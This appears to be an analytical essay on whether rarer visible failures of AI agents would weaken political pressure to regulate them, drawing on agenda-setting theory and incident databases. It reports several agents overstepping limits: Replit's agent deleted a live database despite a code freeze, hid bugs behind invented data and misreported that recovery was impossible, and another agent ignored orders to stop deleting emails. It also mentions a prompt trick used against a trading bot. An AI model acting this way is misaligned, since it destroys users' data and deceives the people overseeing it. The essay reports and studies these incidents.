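# Rarer visible failures of AI agents and the political pressure for regulation

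## The question: do rarer agent mishaps weaken the case for rules?

An AI agent is software that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a database. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and run office workflows. Because agents act on live systems, their mistakes can delete files, spend money or expose private data. Governments have begun to write guidance for agents and laws that require AI developers to report serious failures. Part of the political case for such rules rests on failures that people can see. If agents improve, small public failures may become rarer while severe ones remain possible, and it is unclear whether the pressure for rules would last.

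### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, whose coding agent writes and runs software from plain-language descriptions. Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for software entrepreneurs. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) recounts his posts. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, after running up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days. On the 18th he complained that the agent was hiding bugs behind invented data and reports. Then he found that it had deleted his production database, which held the app's real records.

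According to its own account on SaaStr, the company lost 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing, and had repeated his instructions eleven times in capital letters. After the deletion, the agent's output wrongly stated that recovery was impossible. Lemkin reported on 19 July that the rollback function had worked.

The incident had an ordinary cause. Replit used the same database for testing and live use, so the agent could overwrite real records during tests. The freeze was only an instruction in a chat, and the platform had no way to enforce it.

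Lemkin's post on X about the deletion drew almost 2.5 million views, according to Athrappully (2025), in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. An industry analyst told TechTarget that the event was "a shot across the bow". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, lists it as Incident 1152. A monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, labelled it an "AI Incident". The monitor's machine-written explanation, in *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (OECD, 2025), wrongly describes the data loss as permanent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "Unacceptable" in a post quoted by Fortune (2025). Within 72 hours, by SaaStr's account, he had announced separate databases for testing and live use, easier rollback and a mode in which the agent can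 plan but not act.

None of this coverage mentions a regulator or legislator, and no known official action names Replit. The nearest thing is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), in which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives "deleting a production codebase" as an example of the disruption a malfunctioning agent can cause. The passage does not name Replit, and according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance with the framework is voluntary.

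Lemkin did not ask for a law either. He wanted better guardrails from Replit and shared security standards across the industry. This fits a pattern described in *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'* (2024), in which publicity about an AI failure pushes a technology company to change its system. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) credits high-profile incidents with driving some government policy shifts too, citing the pushback against a discriminatory algorithm in British visa decisions and an American law on AI in job interviews. Publicity about the Replit deletion affected the company but not government policy.

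### Three separate claims

The worry about rarer mishaps combines three claims, about political pressure, the timing of government action, and what developers disclose. Any of them could be true while the others are false.

The claim is that fewer visible mishaps mean fewer angry customers and news stories, and so less demand for rules. For that to hold, the total number of mishaps must fall, not just the number per task. If agents failed a tenth as often per task but did twenty times as many tasks, total failures would double. Demand for rules must also depend on the total, and there are reasons to doubt that it does.

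Governments have already received advice similar to this claim. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) sorts types of AI incident into phases. It proposes that types that are rare or have no evidenced occurrence "may require only passive horizon scanning", while investigators concentrate on types that are expanding rapidly or have become endemic. This is reasonable triage for an agency with a small staff, but the phases track how often a type of failure happens, and a rare failure can still do enormous damage. The paper also proposes that officials flag low-severity cases that go viral, so that media attention does not distort their priorities. The database deletion by Replit's agent looks like a good candidate for that flag.

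The strict claim about timing is that governments act only after one large disaster. A single serious law passed in quiet times would refute it, so the better claim to examine is that without a disaster, governments do little or act late. People who debate AI risk often hope for a "warning shot", an event short of catastrophe that shows everyone the larger danger.

Those hopes also assume that the disaster would be enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a game-theoretic model of a race to build artificial general intelligence to argue that it might not be. In the model, each competitor compares the payoff from leading with the payoff from following. A disaster's harm lowers both payoffs equally, so a warning shot that raises everybody's estimate of that harm leaves the incentive to race roughly unchanged, unless the shock is severe enough that regulators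 impose outside liability or otherwise change the payoffs. The model assumes a winner-takes-all prize, and its result is not evidence of how real governments behave. It does show that "governments wait for a disaster" and "a disaster brings good rules" need separate evidence.

The claim about disclosure is that as failures become rarer, each one does more damage to the developer's reputation, so the developer is more tempted to keep quiet. When agents delete somebody's files every week, a company loses little by admitting to one more deletion, but when it happens once a year, the company that admits it is the only one in the headlines. However, a developer with a good record may find it easy to survive one admission.

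Replit's conduct does not help decide between them, because we do not know whether the company would have announced the deletion unprompted. Masad responded quickly and candidly, but his customer had already published the screenshots, and The Register found nothing about the deletion on Replit's social media accounts when it went to press.

If developers disclose less, visible mishaps decline even when real ones do not. Outsiders would see the same decline whether agents had fewer mishaps or developers disclosed fewer, so political pressure could ease without agents becoming any safer.

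### Agents, incidents and agendas

IMDA acknowledges that there is no consensus on how to define an agent, but finds that definitions share a core of planning, deciding and acting over several steps towards a goal that a user sets. It separates an agent's action-space, meaning what its tools and permissions let it act on, from its autonomy, meaning how far it chooses its own steps. People usually give a more reliable agent wider permissions, which enlarge its action-space, so its failures may become less frequent while the worst of them becomes more harmful.

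An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or took a significant action that nobody authorised. Replit's deletion fits both parts of this definition. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of criteria for escalating incidents to international attention against ten cases. One was an exposed database on a platform for agents. The harm that occurred rated 2 or 3 on a scale where 5 is catastrophic, but exploitation of the flaw could have raised it to 4 or 5. Official definitions differ on whether such cases count. If incidents become scarce, near misses may be most of what is left to learn from, so leaving them out of a definition would become a more serious omission.

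Salience is how prominent a problem is in the minds of the public and officials. The agenda is the short list of problems a government is attending to at a given time. A problem can be salient for a week, as Replit's was among programmers, without reaching the agenda.

DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, counted mentions of infectious diseases in the New York Times and the Congressional Record, the transcript of the US Congress, over 103 quarters from 1995 to 2020. Attention in Congress did not track the number of people who fell ill. A rise of about eight human cases of avian influenza was associated with roughly 32% more entries in the Record, while a rise of about 1.7 million COVID-19 cases was associated with almost 70% more. Diseases differ from software, and the COVID-19 figures cover only nine months. Still, the avian influenza result suggests that a few frightening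 cases can draw considerable attention from Congress, so political pressure may not simply follow the number of cases.

### Kingdon's three streams

The standard account of how a problem gets from the news into law comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people in American health and transport policy for a book published in 1984. He built on the older "garbage can" model of decision-making, in which problems, solutions and participants exist independently of one another and combine unpredictably (Brookings, *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, 2026).

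Kingdon described three streams that develop largely independently. The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream holds the solutions that experts and advocates have worked out, often long before anyone wants them. The politics stream holds the partisan make-up of government, the preferences of interest groups and the national mood as politicians perceive it. A policy window opens when someone can join a problem to an available solution while the politics is favourable. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, stresses that the window stays open only briefly. Advocates with a solution ready, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, try to get it adopted before the window closes.

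Problems can gain attention when an indicator, such as a crime rate, worsens, when feedback shows that an existing programme is failing, or when a focusing event supplies what Kingdon called "a little push".

The three claims fit this scheme fairly well. A decline in everyday mishaps would remove indicators from the problem stream. The claim about timing is that indicators and feedback are never enough without a focusing event. The claim about disclosure is that developers control part of what enters the problem stream.

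The Replit case had two of the three streams, a problem and a solution, but nothing happened on the political side. Separating test data from live data was an obvious remedy, and Replit adopted it within days, which left advocates of regulation with little to propose.

### Birkland's definition, clause by clause

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, to mean a disaster, a symbol that catches on or a policymaker's personal experience. *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland's study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, gave the term a definition that researchers could apply. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, checked COVID-19 against it. They found that the pandemic was harmful and relatively rare, but it was not sudden or confined to one area, and officials knew of it before the public did. The definition can also be applied to Replit.

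| Clause | What it requires | The Replit deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | The event arrives with little or no warning | Met: Lemkin found the data gone |
| Relatively rare | Events of this kind are uncommon | Arguable in 2025, weaker since |
| Harmful, or revealing possible future harm | Real damage, or a credible sign of damage to come | Met, mainly by what it revealed, since the data came back |
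| Concentrated | The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or community of interest | Barely met: it fell on one company |
| Known to policymakers and the public almost simultaneously | Both groups learn of the event together | Not met: the public knew, and nothing shows that officials did |

The Replit incident most clearly fails the last clause, in the opposite way to COVID-19. Officials knew about the pandemic before the public did. Millions of people could read about the Replit incident, but no policymaker is on record as having done so. Birkland's earlier article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), found that focusing events can lead interest groups to mobilise. It also found that groups often fight to expand or contain an issue afterwards, but no group appears to have fought over the Replit incident.

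It is harder to judge how rare these events are. Similar ones have followed, and each makes the next less newsworthy. In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to wipe the production database and all backups of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, causing a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). In July 2026 the AI Incident Database logged two reports, within days of each other, of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleting users' data. One involved a production database and the other most of a founder's home directory.

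This clause also counts against the claim about pressure. If agents improve and deletions become uncommon, a single deletion will fit Birkland's definition better than Replit's did, and its rarity can make it more newsworthy. But rarity doesn't make a deletion more severe or widespread, and DeLeo and colleagues list severity and spread among the conditions that make some focusing events more powerful than others. A deletion that a customer can reverse the next day has very little of either.

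Any verdict on Replit is provisional. Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can know how much attention an event will command until its effects have played out. In his 2019 paper, a conference draft marked as work in progress, he set the period for looking for those effects at two years, which for Replit ends in July 2027. It would be surprising if the deletion of Lemkin's database led to a law before then, but a run of such deletions could matter where one did not. DeLeo and colleagues cite research on flooding which suggests that policy windows tend to open through accumulated experience and seldom through a single event. If that holds for agents, everyday mishaps matter more than the Replit incident implies, and making them rarer would weaken the case for rules.

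### What kinds of evidence there are

No published study appears to have tested any of the three claims directly on AI agents. The available evidence is indirect, and it comes in several kinds:

- Incident counts can show whether visible mishaps are declining, though a lower count may only mean that people report less.
- Theories of political attention supply mechanisms and predictions. One of them, punctuated equilibrium, holds that policy stays stable for long periods and then changes in bursts.
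- Statistical studies of disasters and legislation can show whether laws follow large events, and whether small events add up, in fields with longer records than AI's.
- The histories of nuclear power, airlines and robotaxis can show what became of rules as accidents grew rare, though each industry had its own politics.
- Experiments and polls can show how individuals react to rare harms, which is some distance from how legislatures react.
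- The aftermath of the 2026 agent breaches, including the July break-in at the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, can show how governments respond to severe agent failures, over a period of months so far.
- The dates and texts of incident-reporting laws can show whether legislators waited for a disaster, and which failures those laws would catch.
- Research on disclosure can show when companies report their own failures and when they keep quiet.

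## Incident counts: are visible agent mishaps declining?

The argument about political pressure assumes that people will see fewer agent failures as agents improve. Two public sources count AI failures over time, and both counts have gone up. These increases are limited evidence against that assumption because most of the entries don't involve agents and neither source measures how much people use AI.

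### The totals

The AI Incident Database lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey of the field. The annual figure stayed under 100 until 2022. These totals change after the year ends because editors keep adding older cases. Cybernews, a security news site, counted 346 entries for 2025, according to TechRound (2026). Deepfakes were the largest group in that count, so the total can rise even in a year when agents cause fewer incidents.

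The figures for 2026 are partial. Daniel Atherton, who researches and writes up new records for the database, publishes a list of them every three months. His *AI Incident Roundup* covered 101 records added between August and October 2025 (Atherton, 2025), 108 for November to January (Atherton, 2026), 109 for February to April 2026 and 148 for May to July 2026. The database therefore grew by 257 records in the six months to July 2026, compared with 209 in the previous six months.

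That increase doesn't show that more things went wrong. Atherton warns that the clusters in each list partly reflect what he happened to be researching. Reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo led him to work backwards through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 records from May to July concern Kosovo, more than the 11 he grouped under agents and cybersecurity.

The OECD's monitor is much larger. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, a peak at the time, and Stanford HAI put the monitor's six-month average at 326. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reported a rise of almost 50% between April and October 2025. By mid-September 2026, the monitor's website, *AIM* (OECD, 2025), listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards. The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet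 done so.

According to a remark on the same website, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which seems to point the other way. A conference presentation by the OECD team describes the share as stable while the absolute number rises. In either case, the share isn't a failure rate, because its denominator is news about AI, and newspapers can double their AI coverage without agents carrying out any more tasks. A falling share means that failures make up less of what people read about AI, which may matter for salience, but it doesn't mean that fewer failures are reported.

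### How a failure becomes an entry

Human editors at the AI Incident Database check whether AI was involved enough in each submitted incident to meet the database's threshold. Stanford HAI rates these records as higher in quality, but slower to appear and skewed towards English-language media and conspicuous events. The OECD's software collects news in many languages and labels each event automatically. The OECD acknowledges in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that these events are probably only a subset of all AI incidents and hazards.

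Automation also lets in events that few people would call failures. The monitor's entries for September 2026 include a warning by the chief executive of the Australian bank ANZ about job losses, a US Air Force plan to buy combat drones, and an argument about whether AI could crash the price of Bitcoin. One entry combines the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents with an unrelated copyright lawsuit. The software's labels for how autonomously an AI system acted don't reliably identify agents either. It gave the highest autonomy label to a speech about AI in finance by a deputy governor of India's central bank.

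Both sources depend heavily on the press, so they mostly miss mishaps that nobody published. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, told Bloomberg Government that officials also typically learn about AI failures from the media. The visible count is therefore the relevant one for political pressure, even though it is a poor measure of how often agents fail.

### Everyday mishaps of 2026

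The agent failures that reach the databases are often small and strange. On 23 February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source tool for personal agents, reportedly tried to delete Summer Yue's emails and ignored her commands to stop. Yue is a director of AI alignment at Meta, where she works on getting AI systems to do what people intend.

Twelve days earlier, a coding agent called MJ Rathbun had proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used charting library. After the project closed the request, the agent allegedly published a blog post attacking one of the library's volunteer maintainers. The technology site Ars Technica covered the affair but later retracted its article, which had presented apparently AI-generated text as direct quotations from the same volunteer. The AI Incident Database has one record for the blog post and another for the retraction.

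Other cases look more like the Replit deletion. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reportedly deleted DataTalks.Club's live infrastructure, database and backup snapshots. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, allegedly deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs while tidying a desktop. Counting the PocketOS deletion in April and the two GPT-5.6 Sol reports in July, this kind of failure has now recurred with agents from several companies. Better models haven't eliminated it, although far more people may now be giving agents the access needed to delete things.

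### Does anyone count agents separately?

Atherton comes closest to a count of agent incidents. For February to April 2026, he put seven of the 109 new records in a group for failures of agents and workflow software, where he noted an "uptick", and five in a group for cybersecurity and malicious use. For May to July, he put 11 of the 148 records in a single group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse.

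The drop from 12 records (seven plus five) to 11, and from 11% to about 7% of new records, is not evidence that visible agent mishaps are declining. At least six of the 11 later records concern people who attacked or misused AI systems, such as someone who used a Morse code prompt to trick a trading bot into sending $200,000 in tokens. The two clearest everyday mishaps among the 11, Yue's emails and an internal Meta agent whose advice reportedly exposed sensitive data to the wrong employees, happened in February and March. Atherton also stopped the list at record 1618, which left several agent events from late July for the next edition.

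Too few agent mishaps have been recorded to show a trend in either direction. They are still a minor part of the public record, behind scams and political fakes.

### Rate and count

The number of agent failures falls only when the failure rate drops by a larger factor than usage grows. If agents fail once in every 1,000 tasks, a million tasks produce 1,000 failures. If a later generation fails once in every 10,000 tasks but people give it 20 million, it produces 2,000 failures.

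The number of visible mishaps also depends on press coverage. Suppose actual failures rise from 1,000 to 2,000. If the press reports one in 100 in both periods, the public sees ten failures at first and 20 later. If reporters tire of the subject and cover only one in 1,000 in the later period, the public sees two. Visible mishaps would then fall by 80% while actual mishaps doubled, and people would credit the drop to more reliable agents when reduced coverage caused it.

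The failure rate can also mislead, because people give better agents harder work. For example, an agent might fail at 1% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If its users give it nine easy tasks for every hard one, its overall failure rate is 1.9%. If its successor halves both rates, to 0.5% and 5%, but users trust it with as many hard tasks as easy ones, the overall rate rises to 2.75%.

Researchers can avoid this problem in the laboratory by giving successive models the same tasks and counting the failures. Newer agents very likely do better on many of the tasks that older ones attempted. But most such tests measure whether the agent finished the job, and an agent can finish more jobs than its predecessor while also causing more mishaps like those above, such as deleting things that nobody asked it to touch. Fixed tests also leave out much of what causes trouble in practice, such as vague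 instructions, live data and careless permissions. To learn whether agents in use are failing less often, researchers would need to know how many tasks they carry out and how many go wrong.

Self-driving cars are the only AI systems for which outsiders have anything close to full data on both incidents and use, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. The paper uses these figures to check how well an incident database built from press reports reflects risk.

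### Phases in place of raw counts

Public health agencies also work with late and incomplete reports, so they often place a disease in a phase without claiming to know its exact incidence. The paper does the same for types of AI incident. At first there is no evidence that a type has occurred. It then occurs rarely, and may go on to expand rapidly, meaning that incidents grow faster than use of the technology. If it stays common, it becomes endemic, and this phase is called unmitigated until controls reduce the type's rate and severity, and mitigated after that. In the final phase, the type is rare and mitigated.

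Incidents are therefore rare at both the beginning and the end of this sequence. A handful of reports of agents deleting databases, for example, might mean that the danger has only just appeared or that engineers have brought it under control, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

The researchers correct the raw counts before inferring the phase. They estimate how long reports take to arrive and adjust the counts for recent months to account for reports still to come. They also divide the counts by a measure of use and, where public attention may inflate the numbers, adjust for it using Google search data. They then use statistical models to look for points where the corrected series changes.

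They tried this on 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents, covered by 565 press reports between July 2014 and February 2025. The result was discouraging. The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while California's official record had as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship at all. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting did not produce a significant match. When the researchers sorted each month into a phase using each source separately, the two agreed in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance. (The paper counts 85 months of overlap, although the dates it gives span only 74, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

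The researchers also compared counts with rates for December 2020 to November 2024, the period with mileage data. The number of incidents hardly changed, while incidents per million miles fell by about 0.023 a month. The researchers concluded that growing use, not worsening safety, explains the incidents people saw. That is plausible, and it is the closest match in the AI record to the worked example above. But the p-value for the downward trend was 0.274, so a slope of that size would appear fairly often by chance even if the true rate were constant, and a falling rate is likely but not established even in this best-measured case.

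Their other case was deepfakes, with 296 incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. Nobody records how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers estimated use from the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked eight popular tools, giving older bookmarks less weight. The usage-adjusted incident rate jumped in March 2022, about a year before raw counts surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. Under the paper's own rules, this phase would have counted as endemic and mitigated. The researchers labelled it "unmitigated" instead, because no one had shown that any outside intervention had structurally reduced the risk.

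That decision illustrates the paper's main recommendation that panels of experts declare phases, using the statistics as one input. The paper shows how a panel might have traced the growth of self-driving cars in California from the database alone, using reports about Waymo and Cruise. This assumes that developers rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that incidents mostly follow mileage. The assumption is much harder to justify for agents, because companies regularly connect them to new tools and grant them wider permissions, and either change can make a failure more likely or more harmful without any change in the model.

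Incidents in which agents delete live data could currently be in any of several phases. The uptick Atherton describes would count as rapid expansion only if these incidents were growing faster than the use of agents, and there are no public figures on that use.

### Failures that never reach the count

Most failures in the AI Incident Database became public because someone outside the company found them. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, after removing scams, misinformation and similar cases. Companies' own monitoring detected only 24. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts surfaced the other 456. Much of the coding relied on automated keyword searches, so individual cases may be misclassified, but the imbalance is too large for that to matter much.

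Mumtaz and colleagues suggest that the database probably misses many incidents that companies detect and resolve before outsiders hear of them. If developers got better at catching bad deletions and restoring the data within minutes, customers would be better off and would have less to post about. The visible count would then fall even though agents were making the same mistakes as before, and an agent that can do something irreversible would be just as dangerous.

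Surveys ask companies about incidents directly, so they don't depend on press coverage. In one that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2024, and the same share did in 2025. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. Stanford HAI reads this as an increase, and it probably is one. However, those figures omit 28% of affected organisations in 2024 and 21% in 2025. If many of them had more than five incidents, the average may have changed little. The survey also covers every kind of AI, not only agents, and excludes China.

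Incident databases also differ in what they count. The AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD classes those as hazards, so the same week of agent failures would produce different numbers of incidents in each. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as another unsettled question whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. In July 2026 Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and the AI Incident Database has a single record for it. If a popular agent had a fault that wiped one folder for each of 8,000 customers, the count might likewise rise by one.

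Recent months also look better than they were because incidents are often reported late, so a decline seen only in the last few months may reflect a reporting backlog. The average delay between an autonomous-vehicle incident and its report was 170 days in the public-health study, although the median for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. Yue's emails were from February but did not appear until the list for May to July.

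### Is the premise true?

It is unknown whether the rate of visible agent mishaps is declining. Agents probably fail less often than their predecessors at the same tasks, but there is no public figure for their failure rate in real use, where tasks and permissions keep changing. Agents have repeatedly deleted live data, but the record doesn't show whether these deletions are becoming less common per task.

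Visible agent mishaps have not declined so far. Reports of AI incidents of all kinds have risen in both databases, and nothing in the small number of agent cases up to July 2026 indicates a fall. The true number of agent failures is unknown, and it could be rising quickly if usage is growing faster than reliability is improving. Visible mishaps may still decline, whether because agents improve, reporters lose interest or companies disclose less. But the claim that rarer mishaps are already weakening the case for regulation rests on a decline that nobody has observed.

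## Theories of political attention and what they predict

If visible agent mishaps decline, the effect on the pressure for regulation will depend on how governments notice problems and what makes them act. Political scientists have two influential accounts of this. Punctuated equilibrium explains why policy stays the same for years and then changes in a burst. The issue-attention cycle explains why the public loses interest in unsolved problems. Writers on AI policy also debate a related question, whether a warning shot would lead to good rules.

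### Punctuated equilibrium

From the late 1950s, the dominant view of policymaking was that governments adjust existing policy a little at a time. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed punctuated equilibrium in 1993 to explain the sudden, large changes that this view leaves out. *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) then explained how individual decisions could produce that pattern.

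Theories of political attention start from the fact that officials can attend to only a few things at once. Information is plentiful, because interest groups, think tanks and government agencies all gain by supplying it. An ideal government would weigh every indicator of a problem by its relevance and reliability, combine them into one index and adjust policy in proportion. Real officials tend to fix on a single indicator, which Jones and Baumgartner call "indicator lock". Their example is Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, where policymakers had plenty of information suggesting that something was wrong but treated it as irrelevant until photographs of the abuse came out.

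Officials could come to judge AI agents by news stories about deleted databases. That would work as long as small mishaps and serious dangers rose and fell together, but it would mislead them if agents stopped making small mistakes and could still make very large ones.

Political institutions then add friction. A US law normally needs majorities in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, and opponents can obstruct it at every stage. Few people will go to that trouble over a weak signal. A strong signal can overcome the resistance and win over former opponents, so the response may be larger than the signal justified.

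*Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) illustrates this with Social Security, the US public pension programme. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman pressed for its expansion after 1939, advisory commissions recommended reform, and members of Congress introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. But Congress made only two very minor changes in ten years. In August 1950, Truman signed a law that raised benefits by 77% and covered far more people. Real spending on the programme had grown by 3% in the previous fiscal year, and grew by 25% and 37% in the next two.

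Jones and colleagues mention no disaster in their account of the Social Security reform. Steady pressure was apparently enough, which is evidence against the strict claim that governments act only after a catastrophe. But two presidents and many legislators pushed for change throughout the decade, and regulation of AI agents may not attract such persistent sponsors.

Jones and Baumgartner built a computer simulation to see what friction alone would do. In each period, a simulated government receives a signal about the state of the world, drawn at random from a bell curve. If the signal plus any pressure left over from earlier periods exceeds a threshold, the government responds in full. Otherwise it responds partly or not at all, and the unanswered part carries over to the next period. A later signal in the opposite direction can offset this leftover pressure. Over a million periods, any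 appreciable friction produced long stretches of little change and occasional very large responses. Without friction, the responses followed the same bell curve as the signals.

Real budgets have a similar pattern. Most annual changes in US federal budget categories between 1947 and 2003 were tiny, but far more were huge than in a bell curve. Jones and colleagues compared 15 sets of American data, including hearings, laws, budgets, elections and stock market returns, and found that the harder an institution makes it to reach a decision, the more its output comes in bursts. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, found that this friction increases at later stages of policymaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. A run of small agent mishaps might therefore be enough to prompt a committee hearing but not nearly enough to produce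 a law.

These studies are good evidence that policy changes in bursts, but weaker evidence that ignored warnings cause the bursts. A problem that itself comes in bursts could produce the same pattern even if officials paid perfect attention. Jones and Baumgartner reply that governments face many different indicators, and that a reasonably balanced combination of them should vary along a bell curve. This argument is strong for a whole federal budget but less convincing for a single new technology with few indicators, where one disaster could outweigh everything else.

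### If the small signals fade

Punctuated equilibrium makes different predictions about rarer mishaps depending on whether small mishaps build up pressure or release it. Jones and colleagues compare policymaking to the earth's plates. Friction holds the plates together, small earthquakes release some of the strain, and the rest builds until a large earthquake occurs.

The Replit deletion seems to have released pressure for regulation, because the company's prompt fix left nobody with much reason to ask the government for anything. If most mishaps lead to quick repairs by the developer, they may do little to build demand for law, and advocates of regulation would lose less than they fear if mishaps became rarer. Other mishaps expose a fault that nobody fixes, and those could add to the pressure.

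Suppose small signals do accumulate, with mishaps adding one unit of pressure a month. The government ignores them until the total reaches ten, then corrects policy by ten units, so it acts after ten months. If improved agents produce only a quarter of a unit a month, it acts after 40 months, which leaves more time for the pressure to fade. Suppose also that the underlying danger keeps growing by one unit a month because companies give agents wider permissions. After 40 months, policy is 40 units behind, and the ten-unit correction closes only a quarter of the gap, even though it would look dramatic next to the small mishap that triggered it.

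Jones and Baumgartner also describe a version in which nothing carries over from one signal to the next, and the response is the cube of the signal. Ten separate signals of strength one produce a total response of ten, while one signal of strength ten produces a response of 1,000. Under this version, the disappearance of small mishaps would change little, because a strong government response would always have required a large event.

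The prediction therefore depends on whether governments still take past small events into account when new ones occur. The flood research that DeLeo and colleagues cite suggests that they sometimes do, but the theory is compatible with either answer.

### The issue-attention cycle

Both versions of Jones and Baumgartner's model concern how institutions respond. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, was more interested in the public, and wondered how long Americans' new enthusiasm for protecting the environment would last. He proposed that most major domestic problems go through five stages:

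1. A bad condition exists, and some experts may already be alarmed, but the public pays little attention. Conditions are usually worse at this stage than when the public takes an interest.
2. A dramatic series of events, or something else, alarms the public. People are also confident that the country can solve the problem quickly.
3. People gradually realise that a solution would cost a great deal and would require sacrifices, often from large groups that benefit from the current arrangements.
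4. Interest declines. Some people become discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem and others get bored, and a newer issue usually draws attention away.
5. The issue enters a long period of lesser attention with occasional revivals.

Agent failures have the features that Downs thought made a problem likely to follow this course. Only a minority suffers from them, while many people and some powerful companies benefit from agents. A rule that made agents ask permission before every risky step would take up some of every user's time. Downs also thought the problem must lack exciting qualities or have lost them. He noted that interest in the problems behind the American riots of the 1960s fell sharply once the riots were no longer on television. An agent wiping a company's database was a novelty in July 2025 and is already less of one.

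On this account, attention would fade even if agents kept deleting files at the same rate. Downs believed that public perception of most crises doesn't follow real conditions, so a later loss of interest in agent failures would not show that improved agents had caused it. Rarer failures could still matter at the beginning of the cycle, where Downs wrote of a *series* of dramatic events. If agents fail less often, there may be too few failures close together to alarm the public.

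The cycle also gives advocates of regulation some reason for hope. Governments may create new institutions while the public is alarmed, and Downs thought that these almost always persist after interest declines. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up during its "War on Poverty". It kept running after poverty had faded as a central issue, though with less money than the problem required. Downs was writing only a few years after the office opened, so his example doesn't establish much about persistence. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on US federal organisations and found that their activity peaked during or just after the period of greatest public concern. If public concern about AI agents follows the same pattern, the institutions officials create in the months after a scandal matter more than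 how long the scandal stays in the news. For example, an incident-reporting office that opened while failures were common could keep collecting reports after the public had lost interest.

Critics of Downs have argued that his cycle has too many stages and neglects how new institutions can sustain attention. The second criticism makes building institutions early look even more valuable.

### A simple model of fading attention

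A small mathematical model can combine the main ideas so far: events that attract attention, attention that fades, and a threshold for action. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose that agent mishaps occur at random, at an average rate of *r* a month, and that each adds *s* units of public attention. The attention from each mishap then fades exponentially, with a mean life of *T* months. In the long run:

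- average attention is *r* × *s* × *T*
- the variance of attention is *r* × *s*² × *T* / 2

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far attention typically strays from its average. Suppose *T* is three months and the government acts only when attention reaches 150.

| | Mishaps a month (*r*) | Attention per mishap (*s*) | Average attention | Standard deviation | Extra attention needed to reach 150 from the average |
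|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent mishaps | 40 | 1 | 120 | 7.7 | 30 |
| Rare mishaps | 4 | 1 | 12 | 2.4 | 138 |
| Rare but newsworthy mishaps | 4 | 10 | 120 | 24.5 | 30 |

With frequent mishaps, attention stays close to 120. Ordinary fluctuations almost never raise it to the 150 needed to prompt government action, but a moderately serious failure that adds 30 units would. If mishaps become ten times rarer and each attracts the same attention as before, the average falls to 12, and only an event 138 times as prominent as an ordinary mishap could prompt action. In its strongest form, the conjecture about rarer mishaps is that everyday mishaps keep attention high enough for a medium-sized failure to prompt action, and that without them the government acts only after a disaster.

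Everyday mishaps would also affect how long attention lasts after a disaster. Suppose a disaster adds 300 units of attention. If attention starts from 120, it stays above 150 for almost seven months. If it starts from 12, it drops below 150 after about ten weeks, which is very little time to pass a law through a legislature with as much friction as the US Congress.

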